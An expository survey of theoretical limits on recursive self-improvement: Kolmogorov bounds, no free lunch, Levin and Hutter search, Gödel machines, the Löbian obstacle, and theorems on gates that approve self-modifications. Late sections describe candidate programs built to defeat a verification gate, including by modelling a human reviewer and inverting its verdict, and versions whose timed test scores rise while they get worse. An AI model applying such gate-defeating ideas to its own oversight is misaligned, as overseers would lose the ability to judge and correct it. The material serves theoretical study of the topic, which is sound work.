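Yudkowsky accepts the theorem about K but rejects the conclusion drawn from it. He imagines a short program that simulates a universe in which civilisations arise and spread between galaxies. The whole simulation has a K of perhaps 400 bits. The program's author has a far higher K, because it takes many more bits to specify one particular human brain out of all the possible ones. Yet the civilisations are far more powerful than the author. So a program could exceed its designer even if its K could never rise.

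He takes more seriously an argument based on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this for all programs, but one might do it for all programs up to some length. Suppose a program S does it for every program of up to N bits. We can then run those that halt, collect their outputs, and print the first string that isn't among them. No program of N bits or fewer prints that string, so its K is more than N. But S, the number N and a few lines of code are enough to print it, so S must be about N bits long, give or take about log N bits.

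On this task K does set a ceiling, and a closed program cannot rise much above it. (Shane Legg proved a comparable result about programs that predict sequences.) But Yudkowsky points out that raising K doesn't necessarily raise ability, since a program can raise its K just by storing random bits. He also thinks real programs fall far below the ceiling, and would be astonished if a Turing machine with 500 internal states could solve the halting problem for all machines of up to 50 states.

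Giving the program information from outside doesn't help much with this task either. If a light in the sky flashed the correct answers to halting problems, a program could use them only if its author had happened to build it to treat the flashes as correct answers. Yudkowsky concedes that a mind without senses should be unable to solve certain extremely hard mathematical problems, but he believes humans can't solve them either.

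Some online defenders of the K argument add the premise that P₁ is already the shortest program that performs at its level. Any better program must then be at least as long, and P₁ can write one only if the extra length is very small. The reasoning is sound if running time doesn't matter, but the premise is almost never true of a program that people wrote. For example, a program might predict the path of a thrown ball by storing a hundred measured positions and drawing straight lines between them. Replacing the measurements with the formula for a parabola would make the program shorter and more accurate.

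### Adding information from outside

The bound on K assumes a closed program. If the program also reads data d from outside, we need d as well to reconstruct version n:

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(d) + log₂ n + small terms

Each bit of data can therefore raise the bound by up to one bit. A program that reads a million bits a second from a camera can raise it in eight seconds by as much as the length of a one-megabyte program. Random bits can raise it just as much. In Yudkowsky's example, an artificial evolution runs through 10⁴⁴ organisms, and the winner's K is no more than that of the code that set up the contest. A few million random changes to the organisms would raise K sharply, though most of them would do no good. Changes that followed a short rule for improving the organisms would raise K much less, because the rule would be enough to describe the changes.

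In the message Denis quotes, Mahoney said that recursive self-improvement should use no information that wasn't available at the start. He therefore excluded machine learning, human education and evolution. The bound is relevant to his definition, but that definition leaves out most of the systems people want to know about.

A system built around a trained language model could meet the definition if it had no further contact with the world, but P₁ would then have to include the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Most of the information in those weights comes from text that the designers never read, so K(P₁) can be far larger than the complexity of anything they knew or wrote. The bound limits how much complexity a closed program can add to P₁, and the designers' knowledge is only one part of P₁.

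### What conservation of information forbids

People often argue that a program can't exceed its maker because computation cannot create information, a slogan based on several different theorems.

The data-processing inequality comes from Shannon's theory of information. It applies when Y depends on X, and someone computes Z from Y without looking at X again. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, state it as

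I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

where I(X;Y) is the number of bits that Y reveals about X on average. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in another room, and a witness reports the result correctly 90% of the time. The report carries about 0.53 bits about the coin. However clever a program is, it cannot get 0.54 bits out of it. A self-improving system with no new observations therefore can't learn facts about the world that its existing data do not bear on.

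The inequality does not apply to chess, however. The rules are fixed and fully known, so the best move in a position carries zero information in Shannon's sense, no matter how much work it takes to find. Finzi and colleagues also cite evidence that training a model on data generated by another model can help, although the inequality seems to imply that it adds nothing. They attribute the benefit to the limited computing power of the model that learns from the data.

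Leonid Levin's non-growth results are the counterpart for Kolmogorov complexity. As Zenil and colleagues summarise them, a computation cannot keep producing algorithmic information that its inputs lacked. Finzi and colleagues give a simple inequality of this kind, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, where f is any computation and c is a constant. The bound on self-rewriting programs is the case in which x is P₁ and f is "run this until version n". A program that uses random bits can exceed this limit, but the bits are very unlikely to give it much information about any particular thing outside it.

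Zenil and colleagues doubt that models can improve by training on their own output, but for reasons other than these theorems, which they don't treat as proof that self-improvement is impossible. They regard conservation of information as an upper bound, and note that when resources are limited, different search methods can reach different parts of the same information.

William Dembski and Robert Marks, two advocates of intelligent design, argued that picking a search at random gains nothing over guessing blindly. Suppose a blind guess opens a combination lock with probability p = 1/1,024, and a better search opens it with probability q = 1/2. They credit the better search with log₂(q/p) = 9 bits of "active information" and ask where those bits came from. If searches picked at random succeed with probability p on average, at most a fraction p/q of them, here one in 512, can be as good as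 the better one. The chance of picking such a search and then opening the lock with it is therefore no higher than the chance of opening it with a blind guess.

The arithmetic is right, but critics object to the assumption about averages, which holds if every possible search is equally likely. Evolution and learning programs don't arrive at their searches that way. They work on problems where a small change to a good solution often gives another good one, and they use the results of earlier attempts to choose later ones. The theorem rules out finding a good search by blind luck with little work, but it allows a program to find one by trying things and keeping what works, as Samuel's did.

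## Can one short program learn everything?

Dembski and Marks averaged over every possible search, while the no free lunch theorems average over every possible problem. People often cite these theorems to show that a learner is only as good as the assumptions its designer gave it. Two other results seem to suggest otherwise. One short program can find any answer that a computer can check, and another can solve any precisely stated problem almost as fast as the fastest method that can be proved correct. But Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no short program can learn to predict everything. All of these results are theorems, so any apparent conflict between them must come from their assumptions.

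### Averaging over every problem

Suppose a learner has studied some examples that all had the label 1, and must now label two new points as 0 or 1. Learner A expects the pattern to continue and guesses 1, 1. Learner B expects it to break and guesses 0, 0. The true labels can be any of four pairs:

| True labels | Errors by A | Errors by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
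| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other pair of guesses is also wrong half the time on average, the same as tossing a coin. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) state the general version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. If there are k possible labels and every labelling is equally likely, every algorithm gets an average of (k − 1)/k of the new points wrong, whatever examples it has studied.

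A program that rewrites its own learning rule does no better, because the whole program, including its rewriting, is still a procedure that turns examples into guesses, and the theorem covers every such procedure. People usually conclude that no general-purpose learner can exist, so a designer has to supply knowledge of the domain. If that were right, the designer's knowledge would limit even a program that could change everything about itself.

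The theorem's weak point is its assumption that every labelling is equally likely, which makes the examples worthless as evidence. Lattimore and Hutter point out that under this assumption, even if the sky had been blue for the last 1,000 years, it would be just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Nearly all labellings are also as patternless as a record of coin tosses, so the theorem's average is almost entirely over labellings that nobody can predict.

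*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share much structure, and that the biases of neural networks fit it well. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on facts about the world, which mathematics can't settle. A learner still needs some bias, but that bias might be so broad that the learner's designer needs to know almost nothing about the domain.

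### A preference for short programs

A program can learn with very little knowledge by combining many predictors. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) imagines combining the forecasts of 1,000 stock-market programs without knowing which are good. In the simplest case, each program predicts only "up" or "down", one of them is always right, and we follow the majority. Whenever the majority is wrong, we discard the programs that were wrong, which are at least half of those remaining. After at most nine mistakes, only programs that have never been wrong are left.

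Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, uses every possible program to predict the next bit of a sequence. It gives a program of l bits a starting weight of 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It discards programs whose output disagrees with the data so far, then predicts the bit favored by the programs with more total weight. If a 100-bit program generates the data, the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence is. This is because the weights add up to at most 1, each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, and the correct program's weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is never removed. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) gives a similar guarantee for data with a random element, where the total error is at most the number of bits needed to describe the process that generates the data.

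Marcus Hutter's AIXI model extends the idea from predicting to acting. It weights possible environments similarly and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. Neither method contains any facts about chess, weather or grammar. Lattimore and Hutter call the preference for simplicity a universal bias because it favors no class of structured problems over another. They also prove that if problems occur with probabilities that follow Solomonoff's weights, some algorithm does better than guessing. They call this result extremely weak because the advantage may be tiny.

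The bias still favors some possibilities over others, though. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the method assumes some computable process generates the data, and we can't easily tell whether nature always works that way. The author also has to choose a programming language. Changing the language multiplies each weight by at most a fixed factor, which may matter a great deal after ten observations but hardly matters after a billion.

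A more serious problem is that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Adding up the weights requires knowing which programs will ever produce another bit, which is a form of the halting problem. A computer can approach the right total from below, but it cannot determine how close it is. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already identified the underlying conflict in 1963. As Sterkenburg explains, a method that eventually detects every computable pattern cannot itself be computable.

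### Levin's universal search

A short program can do much more if it is able to check its answers. For example, finding the prime factors of a 200-digit number is hard, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a universal search for problems of this kind, meaning a method that tries all programs in a fixed schedule and so finds any checkable solution eventually. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a version that an ordinary computer could run:

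1. Set a budget of t steps, starting with t = 2.
2. Run every program p of up to log₂ t bits for t × 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾ steps, where l(p) is the program's length in bits.
3. Check every answer that comes out, and stop if one is correct.
4. Otherwise double t and start again.

Short programs get most of the running time, but every program eventually runs. The times allotted in each round add up to no more than t, as long as no program is the beginning of another.

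Suppose a 3-bit program would solve the problem in 128 steps, including the check. It gets an eighth of each budget, so it finishes in the round where t is 1,024. All the rounds together take 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 steps, about 16 times as long as the program needs by itself. Sharing the time costs a factor of 8, or 2ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾, and starting again each round costs a factor of 2. (If the program just misses finishing in one round, the restarts can cost nearly another factor of 2.)

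Levin's search is, in principle, a clear counterexample to the knowledge claim, because the person who writes it needn't know anything about how to solve the problem. Computer scientists still don't know whether any fast method exists for the NP-complete problems, a large class of puzzles and planning tasks whose answers are easy to check. If one does exist, Levin's search already finds their solutions in time proportional to what that method takes.

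The factor of 2ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾ makes the search too slow for all but the shortest programs. For a 20-bit program the factor is about a million, so a program that solves the problem in one second takes about 12 days to find. For a 100-bit program the factor is about 10³⁰, and finding one that runs just as fast takes roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. A hundred bits is about 12 characters of text, and few useful programs are that short.

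Chedid points to a remedy that Solomonoff suggested in 1985. A search can build on what earlier searches found, as people do when they face a new problem. Suppose the 100-bit program consists of five parts that earlier searches found, and four bits are enough to refer to each part. The program is then 20 bits long, and the factor falls from 10³⁰ to a million.

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, works on this principle. It stores its solution to each task so that later programs can call it or copy and edit it. It also lets a program change the probabilities of its own possible continuations while it runs, so what the system has learned can redirect its search. Schmidhuber first had it learn to print k ones followed by k twos, for any k, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. He then gave it the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks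 between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Within a few more days, it found a program that works for any number of disks, reusing parts of its first solution. He ran that program on up to 30 disks, the largest case taking more than a billion moves.

OOPS saved time by changing its own search. But Schmidhuber had chosen the basic instructions it built programs from, including ones for recursion and for changing the search probabilities, and he had given it an easier recursive task first. The experiment shows that a search program can speed itself up, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the program and how much from Schmidhuber's choice of instructions and tasks.

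### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin's search is no use when answers are slow to check. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, avoids checking answers by looking for proofs about programs. His algorithm starts from an exact specification of the problem, which can be a slow program that gives the right results. It then does three things at once:

- It spends 10% of its time listing every possible proof in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program p always gives the same result as the specification and never takes longer than some time bound.
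- It spends 10% working out what those time bounds are for the input it has to deal with.
- It spends 80% running whichever program has the lowest bound so far.

For any program p with such a proof, the total time on an input x is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to compute t(x)) + c

where t(x) is the time bound for p, and d and c depend on p but not on x. Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ steps, and people know a method that takes a multiple of n^2.81. Suppose a method also exists that takes a multiple of n² log n, with a proof that it works, but nobody has found it. Hutter's algorithm would still match it to within a factor of about five on large enough matrices.

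The matrices would have to be enormous because c is so large. If the shortest suitable proof is L bits long, c is roughly 40 × 2ᴸ⁺¹ × L². A proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, makes c greater than 10³⁰⁰ steps, and real formal proofs are much longer. Hutter calls his constants tremendous and describes the paper as a warning about how much theorists hide when they leave constants out. Schmidhuber says guarantees of this kind may be viewed as academic exercises.

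Even so, Hutter's algorithm is short, since it consists of a specification and a fixed piece of code, and on large enough inputs almost no provable alternative is much faster. He concludes that looking for longer programs can save only a limited number of steps. On problems of this type, then, the only limit on a short program is the time it takes. But Hutter says his theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems, and learning from data is usually one of these, because nobody can specify exactly what next year's data will be.

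### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

Legg studied this harder task in a simple form. A predictor reads a sequence of bits one at a time and guesses the next bit at each step. It has learned the sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong. He found that even with unlimited time, memory and data, a predictor that can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity, K, of up to n bits must itself have a K of at least n, give or take a fixed constant.

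The proof builds a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Take a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie:

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit, chosen to be the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence continues 101010…, which is easy to predict, but this predictor gets every bit wrong. The same construction works against any predictor p. A program can generate the sequence by running p, writing down the opposite of its guess, and repeating. This program consists of p and a few extra lines, so the sequence's K is at most K(p) + c, where c is the length of those lines. If p can learn every sequence with a K of up to n, this sequence must have a K of more than n, because p never learns it. So K(p) + c is more than n.

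Learning doesn't help, because p is already a learner, and its guesses can depend in any way on the bits it has read. Self-modification doesn't help either. If p rewrites itself completely after each bit, the program that generates the sequence simulates the rewriting and outputs the opposite of the new version's guess. Guessing at random doesn't help because the generator can estimate how likely each guess is and output the bit that p is less likely to guess, so p does no better than a coin flip.

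Information from an outside source, such as a teacher or a camera, raises this limit, as it raised the bound on self-rewriting programs, because the generator would need the same information to defeat the predictor. Trained weights also count as part of p, so the theorem limits short programs and only indirectly limits the people who write them.

### How much the defeat matters

The theorem guarantees only that for each predictor there is some sequence it can't learn, which may be one that nobody will ever encounter. Simple predictors can also learn extremely complex sequences. Legg's example is a long string of random bits followed by zeros forever. Its K can be as large as we like, but a program that always guesses 0 learns it.

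Legg also showed that the sequences only complex predictors can learn are extremely slow to compute. He describes one short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps whenever n is large enough. After reading n bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts the next bit using the first one that fits the data. It could learn the output of any process we could actually run for long, so in this sense one short program can learn almost everything that matters.

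But that predictor is too slow to use. After 50 bits, it would need about 10³⁰ steps to guess the next one. The time-limited version of the theorem is more relevant to predictors that people can use. Reversing a guess takes almost no time, so a sequence that takes barely more than a second per bit to compute can defeat a predictor that takes a second per guess. Usable predictors may also fail on sequences that are simple and quick to compute. The language models that Finzi and colleagues trained made no progress on rule 30, which takes eight bits to specify.

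Some predictors come close to Legg's bound. For any n, a predictor of about n bits, plus a few multiples of log n, can learn every sequence with a K of up to n. It stores the exact number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. It runs all programs up to that length until that number of them have produced enough bits, then predicts the next bit using one whose output matches the sequence so far. No general method can compute the stored number, so somebody would have to supply it.

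Nobody could prove that they had supplied the right one, either. Legg shows that every consistent formal system has a complexity limit, typically around 1,000 bits. For any level above that limit, the system cannot prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. The argument resembles Chaitin's theorem about K. If such a proof existed, a short program could search for it and print the predictor, which would then have a small K after all. Legg concludes that building very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This restricts what designers can know about their programs more than what the programs can do, so someone could write or train an excellent predictor without ever being able to prove how good it is.

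### Answers that a program can check

A universal search works because it can test each answer and discard the wrong ones without harm. It can reject a million wrong factorizations before stopping at the right one. A predictor can check its candidates against the past, but many that fit the past perfectly disagree about the next bit, and it has to guess before it sees that bit.

Schmidhuber illustrates the difference with an agent that may open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial n, the left box contains 100n Swiss francs and the right box 2ⁿ. The left box contains more in each of the first nine trials, so a search for the best policy on those trials will find "always open the left box", and every check will confirm it. In the tenth trial, the right box contains 1,024 francs and the left one only 1,000. Only an agent that has worked out the rule behind the payments will switch to the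 right box in time for that trial.

Another difference between the two tasks is that Levin's search can run forever if no answer exists, while Legg's predictor must always produce a guess. Legg's proof relies on this requirement because the generator needs the guess before it can write the opposite bit.

Self-improvement can fall on either side of this line, depending on what counts as a better program. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no procedure that always finishes can approve all the real improvements to arbitrary programs and nothing else. Trying every candidate does work if the number of candidates and the length of each test are limited, but it finds only what counts as an improvement on those limited tests.

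### The computability ceiling

Even a program that can rewrite every part of itself can do only what a fixed program can simulate. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, considers an agent that can revise its problem-solver, its evaluator and the part that makes the revisions, any number of times. A fixed program can simulate this agent by storing its complete state, including its current code, as data and carrying out its steps one by one. When the agent rewrites the part that makes revisions, only the simulator's data changes.

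The simulator gives the same answers as the agent. So if the agent can correctly answer a yes-or-no question for every possible input, a program that never changes can too. No fixed program can solve the halting problem for all programs, so no self-rewriting program can either. A finite set of training data doesn't remove this limit, because the fixed program could contain a copy of the data. The agent could exceed the limit only with a source of answers that no computer could work out, and a teacher that is itself a computer program can't provide those.

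Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, take a result of this kind to show that a program can improve itself recursively and still have a limit on how far it improves. They add that internal revision cannot produce the jump in capability that accounts of recursive self-improvement casually assume. This claim is too strong if the jump is just to abilities well beyond those of people. Designing a better engine or proving a hard theorem doesn't require solving the halting problem, and there is no good evidence that people can solve it for all programs either.

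Lu says the ceiling doesn't limit practical improvement. In one of his examples, which works like the program that stores ever more primes, the agent's table of ready answers grows forever, though a fixed program could eventually have worked out every answer in it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* likewise treats computability as a bound on recursive self-improvement that doesn't rule it out. The ceiling also doesn't depend on who wrote the first version, since a better designer working with the same kind of computer would face the same ceiling.

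## How can a program know that a change to itself is an improvement?

A program that rewrites itself needs some way to tell better versions from worse ones. Samuel's checkers program could compare two versions by having them play each other, but few changes are that easy to judge. Some help only much later, or only on inputs that nobody has tried. The program can require a proof that a change will help, run a test that always gives an answer, or judge the change from a limited sample of data.

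### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is worth making. The program starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that the designer has written in a formal language. The axioms describe:

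- how the hardware changes from one step to the next
- which inputs count as rewards, and what computing and acting cost
- what the designer assumes about the environment
- ordinary mathematics and probability theory
- the program's own initial code, including the proof searcher
- the utility function, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life

Describing the program inside the program isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

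The proof searcher runs short proof-writing programs on a schedule like that of Levin's universal search. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something they read in the machine's memory, so they cannot slip in an invalid step. They can also propose new code. The machine switches to that code when a proof ends with a line of this form:

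utility of switching to the new code at time t > utility of carrying on with the current code

The machine first checks that t has not passed, then waits until t and hands control to the new code. This code may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher, except a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

Keeping the current code means continuing the search, so the right-hand side already counts any better rewrite that the search would find later. Suppose the machine has found a rewrite that would add 100 units of reward, but another hour of searching would turn up one that adds 500. The inequality is then false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it. Schmidhuber calls a switch "globally optimal" when making it now is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The guarantee depends on the designer's axioms and utility function, and it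 compares the new code only with what the existing searcher would have found, so the new code may not be the best possible program. As Lu points out, showing that the machine can now answer questions that were out of its reach before would need a separate proof.

Some of these proofs could be short. If a rewrite takes a moment and makes part of the proof searcher run twice as fast, the machine can show that switching is better without calculating the utility of switching or of not switching. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine gets the most reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial program begins with a very long set-up calculation. A short proof could show that it should abandon the calculation and start pressing.

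The proof searcher in Hutter's fastest algorithm never changes, so the algorithm can never reduce its enormous constant overhead. A Gödel machine could replace its searcher with a faster one. But the original searcher has to find the first proof, and Levin's schedule is too slow to find any but the shortest proof-writing programs. In practice, the designer therefore has to choose axioms and a language in which some useful proof is short.

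The designer's other choices also persist. The machine can change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. It can add theorems to its axioms, but it has no guaranteed way to discover that an axiom about the environment is false. If the designer wrongly states that a robot's battery never runs down, the machine may prove that it should delete the code for recharging. This limit comes from the designer, since a more careful one would have avoided the error.

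Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that can express arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and some of these may be about useful changes to a program. Moser and colleagues show that a program that accepts only proved improvements misses infinitely many real ones, whichever sound proof system its designers choose. Proving that a new program beats an old one can require proving that the old one runs forever without giving an answer, and no procedure can list all the programs that run forever.

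Schmidhuber responds that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". This is fair about proof, but people often adopt changes because they tried them and they worked. A Gödel machine can't do that unless its axioms let it derive a proof from the trial. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* extends the optimality guarantee to a self-improvement program based on introspection, but the guarantee still covers only changes that come with a proof.

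### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A further problem arises when a program that relies on proofs considers building another one. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, imagine an agent with a safe default action and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof, in some formal system T, that the suggested action is at least as good as the default. Now suppose the suggestion is to turn into a successor of the same design with a better source of suggestions. The agent usually can't predict what the successor will do, since that would mean doing all of the successor's reasoning in advance. It needs a general argument:

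1. The successor will take either its default action or an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore the successor will do at least as well as its default.

If the successor also uses T, the agent has to prove step 2 within T. This means proving, for every relevant statement S, that if T proves S then S is true. When S is "0 = 1", which is false, the agent has to prove that T never proves S, and therefore that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system like T can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

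By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if it can already prove S. An agent that could use step 2 could therefore prove that every action is at least as good as the default, and it would approve anything. Without step 2, it can't approve even obviously safe rewrites. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty, now known as the Löbian obstacle, in 2013.

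Fallenstein and Soares use a button to show why the agent can't just assume step 2. The agent's only goal is for the button to be pressed eventually, and at each step it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting seems safe. But the same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. This is called the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, presses the button because it can't complete the argument for waiting. The same obstacle stops it from approving good rewrites. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes the same dilemma: agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent,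 while agents that trust their future selves without a reason may put off tasks forever.

Fallenstein and Soares discuss two ways around the obstacle. The simpler one uses a sequence of formal systems. T₀ is ZFC, T₁ adds axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ does the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, but this method allows only seven rewrites. Starting with a higher system allows more rewrites, but the number is still finite.

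The other way uses an infinite sequence of systems, each of which proves that the next is reliable. This allows any number of rewrites, but it works only for certain statements, roughly those claiming that a condition a computer can check holds at every time step. "The program never destroys the world" is an example, if the environment is computable. Fallenstein and Soares show that some comparisons of total future reward also fit this form.

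*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes instead that all the successors use the same nonstandard formal system. An agent may act on a conclusion that is assertible to a required degree, even if the agent can't show that the conclusion is true. The required degree is an unspecified, very large number. The requirement seems to become stricter with each successor, but the criteria are effectively equivalent because the numbers have no definite values. The paper describes a standard solution as unlikely. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle also makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid it.

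Another possibility is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. It sketches proofs that certain agents that maximise expected utility would never strictly prefer to modify themselves. The proofs assume that an agent's success depends on what it does and not on how it thinks. One proof, for an agent that makes its decisions one at a time, also assumes that these decisions don't interfere with each other. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

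These results also don't show how a self-improving program could recognise a helpful change, because they give conditions under which an agent has no reason to change. Using probabilities doesn't automatically solve the button problem either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier system, which used probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

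The obstacle applies to any judge who accepts only what a fixed, consistent system of this kind can prove. A mathematician who followed that rule couldn't certify a colleague who also followed it. Fallenstein and Soares justify the original agent by their belief that T proves only true things, which they can't prove in T. People avoid the obstacle by accepting some conclusions without proof. A designer can write a program that does the same, though it may sometimes be wrong.

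### A test that must always give an answer

Working systems that edit their own code usually test changes instead of proving anything about them. AIDE², for example, keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026).

The theorem of Moser and colleagues limits what such tests can guarantee. They define a gate as a program that looks at a proposed change and always stops with a verdict, accept or reject. To prove that no gate can accept all the real improvements and nothing else, they use a very simple score: a program gets 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it gets 0. Suppose the current program p outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate q works as follows:

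1. Run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

The gate is wrong either way, because q scores 0 if the gate accepts it, which is no better than p, and 1 if the gate rejects it, which is a real improvement. The first step requires q to have access to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. Legg used the same method to defeat predictors, by computing the judge's answer and doing the opposite.

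Moser and colleagues show that several obvious repairs fail:

- **Searching:** The gate might only have to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and it might be allowed to read the code that generates the list. The generator can still include a candidate that does the opposite of whatever the search decides.
- **Randomness:** Suppose a gate tosses coins and gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time on any candidate. A program without randomness could go through every sequence of tosses and take the more likely verdict, which would make it a gate of the impossible kind.
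- **Secrecy:** Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. A proposer that sees enough verdicts may also learn to predict them.

They acknowledge that the basic theorem is close to Rice's theorem on the behaviour of arbitrary programs. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that exploits the gate, and it extends the result to searching.

The theorem rules out only a gate that accepts every good change and rejects every bad one. Either condition can be met alone, by accepting everything or by rejecting everything. A practical gate can reject any change whose effect it cannot determine, and a program can keep improving for a long time even if it misses most of the available improvements.

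Moser and colleagues say that their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate isn't a computable procedure. This exemption follows from their definitions and isn't evidence that people would judge better. If a candidate contained an accurate enough model of its human reviewer, it could predict the reviewer's verdict and do the opposite. A reviewer can answer "I don't know", but a designer can let a program give that answer too. So the limit applies to any judge, human or not, who must answer yes or no for every program and whose verdicts a program can compute.

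### Passing every test while getting worse

The guarantees hold again if the test has limits. Suppose the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, allows a fixed time to generate each one, and runs each candidate for at most T steps. It can then try them all and, if any score higher than the current program within T steps, pick one of those. The contrary candidate no longer causes trouble, because it would have to run the whole search inside itself. That search includes running the candidate for up to T steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

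But a program's score within T steps may not measure what people want in the long run. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs whose scores on the timed test rise while their actual performance gets worse. On some of the six tasks in the series below, a program wastes time until just after the limit and then gives the right answer.

| Version | Right, in time | Right, too late | Wrong | Timed score | Tasks it can solve |
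|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and another one wrong. All three updates pass the gate without any attempt to predict or deceive it, and the program goes from being able to solve six tasks to being able to solve three. With any even number of tasks, the same construction raises the timed score from zero to half the total, while the program loses the ability to solve the other half.

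Whether this counts as getting worse depends on how useful a late answer is. For a program that has to brake a car, version 3 is the best of the four. For a program that looks for mathematical proofs, an answer that takes a week may be as useful as one that takes a minute, in which case the timed test has picked the wrong version. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing again with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss in this example. They leave open how quickly the two scores could diverge if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

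The designer chooses T, so a loss like this one may be the designer's fault. But every judge has to stop evaluating at some point, and a person who gave each version the same amount of time would approve the same three updates.

### Judging from a limited sample

The tests described so far use a fixed list of inputs. If a program has to deal with new cases, its test examples are only a sample of the cases it may face, and a version that does better on the sample may do worse on the rest. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when a program that changes how it learns can still learn reliably from such samples.

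In the main example, each data point is a number between −1 and 1 with a label, plus or minus. The learner predicts the label from the sign of a polynomial. It can change how it looks for a polynomial by switching between update rules on a fixed list. It can also raise the degree of its polynomials by one whenever that increases its own measure of utility, such as how well it fits the data so far. Raising the degree changes which predictions it can make.

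A polynomial of degree d can change sign up to d times, so degree 19 is enough to fit any labels on 20 different points, even labels that came from coin tosses. Each time the learner raises the degree, it can fit the data at least as well as before, and it may end with a perfect score when there was nothing to learn.

The VC dimension measures this kind of flexibility. It is the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Polynomials of degree 1 can produce all four labellings of two points, but they can't produce plus, minus, plus on three points in a row, so their VC dimension is 2. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1.

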